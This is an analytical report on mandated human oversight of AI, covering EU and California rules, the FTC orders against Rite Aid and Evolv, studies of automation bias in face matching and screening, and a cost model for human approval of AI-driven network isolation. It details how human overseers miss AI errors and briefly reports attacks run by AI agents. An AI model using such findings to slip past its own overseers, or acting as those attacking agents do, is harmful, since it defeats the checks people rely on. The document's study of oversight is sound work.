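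According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft adds another condition for infrastructure, which is that the deployer's government must have designated it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. A designated water company might therefore have to assign trained overseers to a system that a smaller, undesignated neighbour can run without them. Designated companies don't have to tell the provider about their status, but they can demand a compliant product in their purchasing documents.

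The cybersecurity exemption is less certain when software can act on industrial equipment. In the Commission's example, the AI only alerts security staff and is separate from the systems that run the grid. An AI that can disconnect a substation's controller could itself cause a power cut. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A recital helps interpret an article but can't override it, so the provider of such a tool would be unwise to rely on Recital 55 alone.

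Article 4 of the Act still applies to exempt tools, but the amending regulation weakened it. Firms originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Whether a human in the loop changes the classification

Under the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person review the system's output. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't change the classification. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to provide for human oversight, and it would make little sense if fulfilling that duty removed it.

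Human involvement can still indirectly affect whether a listed system is exempt. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the kind of human involvement may help show that a system's task is this limited. But a provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring a person to take part.

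Two of the Commission's own examples make this principle look less firm, because a provider could describe the same product to fit either one. An AI that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns and grid stability, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then merely enriches the operator's decision.

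Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present the product as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the sales material promotes them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. For example, a retailer that adapted a general video search tool to recognise known shoplifters could become responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

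The Commission's website still presents these guidelines as a draft, and the consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups complained the draft could cover too many systems. In *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected adoption by the end of 2026, but in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

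### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including face matching and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile issued guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

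Older systems may stay exempt for much longer, because the rules will not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Under the European Union regulation, this exemption covers every unit of the same type. If a provider sells its first face-matching system of a given type in November 2027, a stadium could buy an identical one in 2029, and neither the provider nor the stadium would owe the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Security software changes often, so whether a system stays exempt will often depend on which changes count as "significant".

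### California's approval bill

California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have gone further than the AI Act by requiring human approval before a system acted. It would have applied only to state agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, not to private power companies or hospitals.

The last version of the California bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 833*, covered AI that an agency used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to infrastructure. It would have required a person to monitor the system in real time, and to review and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. The bill did not exempt AI used solely for cybersecurity, though it left firewalls and antivirus software out of its definition of "automated decision system", a separate category. An AI that isolated computers controlling a dam might well have needed approval under the bill. The EU's position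 on such a tool is unclear.

The bill also contained a wide exception. If the agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead, while still monitoring it in real time. But the bill did not define that phrase, set a frequency for the reviews or require anyone outside the agency to agree. Waiting for a person slows down almost any automated system, so an agency that wanted the exception could probably have justified it. An earlier version of the bill exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise.

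McNerney also dropped a duty to report AI failures. Those reports would have covered how well human oversight had detected or prevented each incident, which a regulator would want to know. The remaining check was an annual assessment by the agency's own oversight staff, with a summary for the state's Department of Technology.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) sets out the arguments. McNerney said California had no standard approach to overseeing AI in its most vital sectors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that agencies cannot learn by trial and error with critical infrastructure, and that an accident would cost far more than the oversight. Business groups led by TechNet objected that failure reports could expose trade secrets, that the deadlines would distract staff from fixing the problem, and that it was unclear who had to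 report. The committee thought removing the reporting duty had met the business groups' main concern. Its analysis contains no objection from those groups to human approval itself.

The same document gives a reason to be wary of self-assessment. The Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, which help make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. All 198 that replied said no. The committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI in the agencies that manage infrastructure.

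The state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August 2026, six weeks after agencies were supposed to have their oversight in place. The two-year session has since ended, so the proposal would need a new bill. (SB 813, another California bill, concerned outside verification of AI.)

### The utilities bill

McNerney's SB 1011, introduced in February 2026, would have extended compulsory human approval to electricity and gas companies. It would have required a person to approve the output of every high-risk automated system, and that person had to be a licensed engineer if the output amounted to an engineering decision (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026). High-risk systems could not have acted or updated records on their own. Companies would also have had to log every action, file a safety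 plan and test each system for 18 months before using it.

The bill's supporters were mainly trade unions, and it protected jobs as well as safety. It required companies to give unions 180 days' notice before introducing a system that materially affected their members' work, and it restricted layoffs. McNerney argued that AI makes mistakes that could damage equipment, cut off thousands of homes or endanger lives.

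The committee's staff found a serious problem with the bill's definitions, which covered long-established devices that contain no AI. An automatic recloser detects a fault on a power line, cuts the power and restores it if the fault was temporary. Automatic valves can shut off gas after an earthquake. Both work because they act without waiting for human approval, so a rule requiring approval could have stopped companies from using them to prevent fires and injuries. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems for public utilities. It pointed out that the bill exempted spam filters and firewalls but not reclosers.

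The staff suggested limiting the bill to AI and having the state's utilities regulator write standards. Companies would file plans explaining which models they used and how they kept them safe, and the regulator could prohibit a dangerous model. This would have replaced a single required step with something close to a management rule. In May 2026, the bill went to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote.

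### Cybersecurity laws and industrial guidance

An EU hospital that is not subject to Article 14 will often still have to comply with NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as health, energy and transport. Under NIS2, an organisation's managers must take training, approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and can be liable for failures. The organisation must have procedures for handling incidents and assessing whether its defences work. NIS2 does not require a person to approve or review each action by a security tool, and its preamble encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks.

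DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025 and also makes management responsible. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to detect unusual activity and alert the staff who respond to incidents. Its approach to isolating systems is nearly the opposite of SB 833's. It requires firms to design networks whose connections they can cut instantly, and it lists automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during an attack among the techniques firms may adopt.

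New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires each firm to put a qualified person in charge of security and to monitor its systems. Every year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must either certify that the firm materially complied or acknowledge that it did not, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. The state's Department of Financial Services said its October 2024 guidance on AI added no new requirements. A New York bank can therefore let AI isolate a computer without human approval, as long as this fits the bank's own risk assessment.

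Official advice on industrial equipment puts more weight on human judgement. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, build in safe fallbacks for when the AI fails, and not let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but a regulator or insurer could require operators to follow parts of it.

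### The orders against Rite Aid and Evolv

The US has no general law like the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of misusing facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software alerted employees when a shopper resembled someone on a list of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. Employees acted on false matches, following shoppers, searching them or calling the police. Over five days, a single picture on the list produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle.

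Rite Aid employees received the alerts and decided what to do, so there was a human in the loop. But the FTC said the company had not tested the software's accuracy, had put poor-quality pictures on the list and had not trained employees adequately about false matches. An employee in Seattle could not know that a store in New York had just received an alert for the same face. Someone reviewing the totals could have seen immediately that most of the alerts had to be wrong.

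Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it later used any automated biometric security system, it would have to test the system for accuracy, train the operators, investigate complaints and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. These process duties go well beyond having an employee look at each alert. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so how well the duties would have worked will probably never be known.

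In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers about how reliably its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The scanners screen people at the entrances to schools and other buildings. In one incident, a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Under the settlement, Evolv may not misrepresent how well its products work, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

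The Evolv order holds the company to whatever results it advertises, but doesn't require its scanners to find any particular share of weapons. This gives buyers some protection without a regulator having to set a target, but a seller can comply by promising less. The order also doesn't address a school that buys an honestly described scanner and then ignores the alarms.

### What an appointed overseer proves

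Under most of these rules, a firm needs something to show an inspector, and appointing an overseer produces plenty of documents. For example, a stadium that has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 can appoint two overseers with written job descriptions, send them on the provider's course and keep the certificates. It can give them written authority to reject a match, and set the software to require two separate logins before guards approach anybody. It can then show the inspector the certificates, the written instructions and a log with two names beside every match.

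These records show that the stadium did not leave the job to whoever was free, and they identify two people an investigator can question after a mistake. If the second login is missing, the inspector can prove a breach without working out whether the match was right. Requiring somebody to be responsible may also make managers think about the risk before they buy the system, although the records cannot show that they did.

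But the log would look the same if the second person confirmed the first person's decision without checking it. A certificate shows only that somebody attended a course, so it doesn't prove they can tell two similar faces apart in poor light.

The log also doesn't show which false matches both people confirmed, unless somebody later established who the person in the picture really was. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the stadium to measure how many errors its overseers miss. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU is relying on human oversight to reduce risks without evidence that it works.

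## Do human overseers catch the AI's mistakes?

Two names beside a face match in a stadium's log show only that two people agreed with the software. Researchers have tested how reliable such agreement is by asking people to check a system's answers, some of which are wrong. People catch some of the mistakes but approve many others, and they reject some correct answers. Most of this research covers face matching and baggage screening. Much less of it covers analysts who judge security alerts, so any conclusion about the hospital group's overseer has to draw on studies of other tasks.

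### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead an overseer to approve a wrong proposal, or to overlook a real problem because the software raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from aviation and other monitoring work with older automation. It also cites evidence of the bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

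*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds a pair, and decided whether both pictures showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could keep or change their own. The researchers made the system wrong on six pairs and truthfully told everyone that it was right 92.3% of the time.

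Working alone, people judged pairs of faces correctly 65.3% of the time. The system's advice raised this to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying every answer. The system gave each of the 129 people six wrong answers, 774 in all, and in 138 of these cases people abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for people who had felt certain. Switching also corrected 1,513 wrong answers on the other pairs, so following the system was sensible overall, even though it made people poor at catching its errors. Unlike most real checkers, the participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice.

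The experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* imitates police work more closely. Participants compared a criminal's face with several candidates, each with a similarity score that the researchers had assigned at random. They judged the candidates with high scores to look more like the criminal. Every candidate was innocent, yet 74% of participants picked one. That figure reflects both the influence of the scores and a general readiness to choose somebody.

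Professionals may do better than these volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work. A hospital analyst who will have to explain a disconnected scanner to a surgeon has more reason to check than someone who earns a few pence per answer. The analyst can also search the logs for independent evidence, whereas a face checker often has only the two pictures.

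Professionals can still miss an AI's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live face matching in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

### Mistakes that look right

Better software makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain can be harder to spot. When police raise the threshold for a face match, for example, they remove false matches between people who look only vaguely alike, leaving those between people who look very similar.

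Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people catch false matches made by four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged twelve pairs of faces, nine of which were false matches, without seeing the algorithm's answer. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur at a loose setting, where an algorithm mistakes between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers for the same person. They accepted 21% of the false matches that still occur at a strict setting, where the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

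A strict threshold is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the study's rates reviewers would accept about 90 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two. Most of the improvement comes from the software setting, but a police force that tightens it should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining false matches.

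The choice of algorithm also mattered. All four were about equally accurate, but at the strict setting volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from the worst algorithm as from the best. A buyer who compares only advertised accuracy figures would miss this difference.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, perhaps because the test contained so many false ones that they tended to answer "different". In real use, false matches are usually rarer, the pictures are worse and the reviewer often knows what the software decided. These differences suggest that untrained reviewers would accept more false matches at work than they did in the test, though Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better.

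### Rare mistakes

Only one in 50 of the hospital's isolation proposals is wrong. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. In one mock baggage screening task, people missed four times the share of threats when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* help explain this by showing that as threats become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that it is safe.

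People also miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people checked pairs of photographs for mismatches, as a border officer does with a passport. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. If the hospital's overseer behaved similarly, they would miss about ten of the 20 wrong isolations each month instead of five. The true number could be higher, because wrong proposals make up only 2% of the total, or lower, because the overseer can investigate further. Experience does not remove the problem, since *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these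 were rare.

The gun detection reviewers at Kenwood High School rarely saw a real gun, so they had learned to expect false alarms like the bag of crisps they dismissed. A blurred picture of an actual pistol would be a more dangerous test, because after hundreds of umbrellas and phones they might dismiss that too. The hospital's overseer is most likely to make the opposite mistake and approve something that should be rejected.

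Overseers can also do harm by overruling software when it is right. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners the answers of a real algorithm that made no mistakes on the test's 160 pairs, and told them it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar ones. Nobody matched its perfect score. At the hospital, an overseer who rejected 16 of the 20 wrong proposals but also 5% of the 980 correct ones would leave 49 computers with intruders on them connected.

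### Long watches

Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on this to study why British radar operators missed signals. Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

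Gaube and colleagues likewise list prolonged passive monitoring among the tasks that people do badly. How much this matters to the hospital depends on the overseer's role. If proposals arrive evenly day and night, someone approving them gets one about every 44 minutes and can do other work in between. Someone watching a screen of automatic isolations for anything odd has a job much more like the task Mackworth studied. The person in the self-driving test car in Arizona had a similar job, and was allegedly watching television before the crash.

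Shorter shifts should help with fading attention, but people can miss rare mistakes even in their first minute at work.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system must meet all four of their conditions to be effective at reducing its risks. They drew the conditions from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science.

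Causal power is the ability to change what happens. The hospital's overseer has it if rejecting a proposal keeps the computer connected. A reject button gives no causal power if the software isolates the computer after 30 seconds regardless, or if the overseer's screen loads after the computer is already isolated.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The overseer needs to know why the AI flagged this computer, whether anyone is using it to treat a patient, and what an intruder could do if the computer stayed online. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but a message that reads "threat score 87, approve?" gives too little information.

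Self-control means the person can choose an action and carry it out. Someone at the end of a double night shift may lack it. Sterz and colleagues also apply this condition to work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, which makes self-control partly the employer's responsibility.

Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hospital can undermine this without hiring anyone malicious. If it judges analysts by how quickly they clear the queue, they have a reason to approve everything.

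These conditions help identify what human oversight lacks, but they don't specify how effective it must be. Sterz and colleagues deliberately use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision.

Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into more practical questions. Suppose a technician installs an update on a hospital scanner, and the AI wrongly flags the burst of activity as an attack. The maintenance schedule would reveal the error, but it may be in a system the overseer cannot open. It may be on the screen in small type below 20 other fields, where the overseer misses it. Or the overseer may read it without knowing that this kind of update sets off alarms. A better screen could solve the second problem, but the hospital would have to connect its systems to solve the first and train its staff to solve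 the third.

Gaube and colleagues assess intervention by asking whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a suitable action exists. An overseer who suspects that a scanner's alarm is false may need an option between full isolation and doing nothing, such as blocking one account until the scan is finished.

The conditions help to show where oversight failed in the Kenwood case. The district's safety staff knew enough to cancel the alert, and nothing suggests that they were distracted or careless. They had causal power over the alert's status, but not over the people who had already received it. The principal lacked epistemic access, and called in the school's police officer without noticing the cancellation. More careful review of the image would not have prevented either failure.

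### Green's objection

Green thinks many oversight rules should not exist in their present form. Green surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can satisfy the restriction on automated decisions by having someone sign them. None of the policies defined "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that letting people overrule software often makes decisions worse, because they are bad at telling which of its answers to reject. His main evidence comes from several parts of the United States, where judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so locked up more people. Some judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with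 the same risk score.

Green's larger complaint is that these rules make flawed software acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. Because of concerns about errors and bias, the court required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. Green objects that neither measure improves the predictions. If officials distrust a program so much that they want people to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

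The hospital's board might similarly refuse to buy software that disconnects clinical equipment by itself, then agree once the supplier adds an approval button. If the overseer catches only half of the mistakes, the board has accepted a danger it meant to avoid. Green adds that such arrangements shift responsibility from the managers who chose the software to frontline staff who have little power over it.

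He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that its staff can perform the oversight it plans. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Publishing the details of a security system could help attackers, so a hospital or police force might have to show some of the evidence to a regulator in private.

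Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms seems too strong as a general rule. He acknowledges one study in which child welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and an AI model on 33,819 images, using an expert's second judgement. Inspectors correctly cleared 4,473 images that the model had wrongly flagged, and found contraband in 339 that it had passed. The model, in turn, found contraband in 840 images that inspectors had passed, and correctly cleared 745 that they had flagged.

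The inspectors and the software therefore made different mistakes, so the inspectors were clearly doing more than copying the software, and each had a chance to correct the other. The published categories do not include contraband that both missed, so the real miss rates could be higher.

Green's demand for evidence still holds despite this objection, because some overseers do well and others do badly, and a deployer cannot know which it has without checking. The practical question is whether the deployer can make good oversight more likely.

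### Training and practice

Telling people to be careful does little. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Hua's participants knew exactly how often the system was right and still gave up correct answers when it was wrong. This suggests that the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may have little effect if providers meet it with a warning.

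Sterz and colleagues recommend training people on the system's actual errors, and cite research in which this helped them recognise such errors later. The hospital could collect last year's false alarms and have new overseers work through them alongside real attacks. They would learn, for instance, to recognise the false alarm that a scanner update can trigger.

Experience is not a substitute for training. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a person in lists of similar faces that software had selected from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Hua and colleagues note that facial examiners, who train to compare individual features, reliably outperform novices. A police force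 that relies on face matching should therefore ask what training its operators have had, as well as how long they have worked there.

Airports also give screeners practice while they work. Software projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately confirms if the screener spots it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fakes on average, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. They may not catch real threats at the same rate, because real threats may look different.

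Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether extra targets like these help people find the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on only 10% of the 250 ordinary screens. In one version, the researchers scattered another 50 screens among them, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens in this version, and false alarms remained rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and did little to help people find targets of a different shape.

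To copy that mixture, in which a quarter of screens contained a target, the hospital would have to add about 300 fake wrong proposals a month to its 1,000 real ones. This would be a lot of extra work, and the fakes would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Other attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed, including making them wait before they answer. A second searcher helped in some experiments but not in others. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people read each image.

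### Changing what the overseer sees

A designer could try to reduce automation bias by hiding the AI's answer until the overseer asks for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this with 80 people in Germany in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). For half of the 160 face pairs the AI's answer appeared immediately, and for the other half people could request it. They did so about 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy did not improve. People who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct answers, while those who asked tended to follow the answer they got.

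More detailed answers have not clearly helped either. Mueller and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the verdict "match" or "mismatch". But seeing only the verdict made them more likely to say "match" and too confident about difficult pairs, which is a reason to prefer the score. Kokje and colleagues describe the research on explanations as very mixed. In some studies people made better decisions with explanations, and in others they trusted wrong advice more.

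Results have been better when the person and the algorithm judge separately and their judgements are combined afterwards. Kokje and colleagues cite a study in which combining one facial examiner's ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The person provides a second opinion but does not make the final decision, so this arrangement might not satisfy a law that requires someone to be able to override the system.

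Another option is to send people only the cases the software is unsure about. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests this for face matching, because more of the algorithm's errors fell close to its threshold. Suppose 15 of the hospital's 20 wrong proposals were among the 100 the AI was least certain about. An overseer who reviewed only those 100 would see a wrong one about every seven cases instead of every 50, and would have ten times as long for each. The other five wrong proposals would go through unchecked, so the hospital would need to be sure that none of them could affect an operating theatre.

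### Workload and authority

Giving people a few more seconds does not help much by itself. In Hua's experiment, participants who saw each pair for ten seconds reached 79.8% accuracy with the system's help, compared with 77.6% for two seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell from its unaided level by 31% with ten seconds and by 44% with two. The gap between those two drops could be chance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

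How people use the time may matter more. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops on education, not security. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' opinions, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

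The evidence on authority is also indirect. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. People who cannot change the outcome plausibly also look less carefully, but feeling less involved does not show that they miss more mistakes.

Overseers may also hesitate to use their formal authority. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they think they could not explain the override well, although having to justify decisions can also make people more attentive. To keep overseers attentive without discouraging overrides, a hospital could ask them to explain a random sample of their decisions, including both approvals and rejections.

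## Should a person approve each action before it is taken?

Requiring approval before each action delays the right actions as well as the wrong ones. If a person has to approve each isolation, the 980 computers that the hospital group's AI correctly flags each month stay connected until someone reviews them. Whether catching some of the 20 mistakes is worth this delay depends largely on how much an intruder can do in the meantime.

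### How fast intruders and defenders move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they control to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells defence software, measured an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated response to attacks, found an average of 34 minutes, and its fastest took four minutes. Both companies gain if customers think that people respond too slowly, and they can only time intrusions that somebody detected, but their averages are close. If the AI raised the alert early, an overseer who answered within five minutes would do so before the average intruder reached a second computer.

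Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measured a different interval, from one criminal group's break-in to its hand-over of the access to a second group. The median was 22 seconds (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Mandiant also found that intruders had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. In cases like these, slow detection causes far more delay than approval would.

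These figures describe 2025, and attackers have since given more of the work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because agents leave hardly any gap to measure. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Microsoft, which also sells security software, says AI has cut the time attackers need for the steps after a break-in from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). Some of these attacks are slower. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one that took just under ten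 hours.

ReliaQuest says defenders take four minutes to contain a threat with automation and 16 hours by hand, though its press release gives the 16 hours both as a maximum and as an average. The comparison doesn't show how much of that time was spent waiting for approval. If AI has already gathered the evidence, an overseer on duty might need only a few minutes to decide.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, published its detection and response times after an attack in September 2026. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent took full control of the institute's ticketing system within seconds. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the damage. Its volunteers had to assemble in person. A hospital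 whose only approver is asleep faces a similar delay, and a better approval screen won't shorten it.

The software itself can add very little delay. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) timed several detection methods in a simulated network modelled on Google's. One method took a median of three seconds to detect an attack when it read events as they arrived, and a language model took about one to six seconds to judge each alert, depending on the model. When the first method processed events in hourly batches instead, detection took about 39 minutes. That is longer than the average breakout time, so an attacker can spread to other systems before an overseer sees anything.

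### When approval pays

The hospital can set the benefit of approval against its cost. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, h the share of wrong proposals the overseer catches, and W the cost of a wrong isolation. D is the average cost of delaying a right isolation, and R is the cost of one review. Approval pays when

h × p × W > (1 − p) × D + R

Suppose W is $20,000, D is $100 and R is $20 (these costs are invented), and the overseer catches half of the wrong proposals. Since 2% of proposals are wrong, approval saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $200 per proposal and costs 0.98 × $100 + $20 = $118. Over 1,000 proposals a month, the hospital gains $82,000. If D is $300 instead, approval costs $314 per proposal, and the hospital loses $114,000 a month.

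D is the hardest number to estimate because most delays cost nothing, but a few let an intruder reach the whole network. If a delay leads to $500,000 of damage once in 5,000 cases, D is $100, and if once in about 1,700 cases, D is $300. Few hospitals could say beforehand which rate applies to their own network.

Approval can also start to cost more than it saves as the AI improves. If only 1% of proposals were wrong, an overseer who still caught half of the wrong ones would save an average of $100 per proposal, at a cost of $119. The overseer would probably catch less than half, since people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

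So far the calculation assumes that the overseer never rejects a correct proposal. If b is the share of correct isolations the overseer blocks and B is the further cost of each such error, the right-hand side gains the term (1 − p) × b × B. If leaving an intruder connected costs another $20,000, the monthly gain of $82,000 covers only four of these errors. An overseer who blocked 5% of the correct isolations would cost the hospital $980,000 a month, so a suspicious overseer can do much more harm than one who approves everything.

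### Approval only for critical machines

The cost of a wrong isolation averages $20,000 but varies widely between computers. Suppose 100 of the month's proposals concern clinical machines, where a wrong isolation costs $110,000, and 900 concern office computers, where it costs $10,000. With D at $100, approval costs $118 per proposal and saves $1,100 for a clinical machine but only $100 for an office computer. Requiring approval only for clinical machines gains $98,200 a month, compared with $82,000 for requiring it for every proposal. With D at $300, the clinical-only policy still gains $78,600.

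The overseer gets about three proposals a day instead of 33, but has to be reachable at night and know what each machine is doing for patients. An intruder may also do more damage on a clinical machine than on a laptop, which would raise D and reduce the gain.

This arrangement fails when the hospital's equipment list is wrong. If the list describes a laptop that controls an infusion pump as office equipment, the AI will isolate the laptop without asking. Poor records also cause false alarms. In Canale's simulation, removing the list of devices and their owners raised one detection method's false alarms from 31 to 51 a day.

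### Review after action

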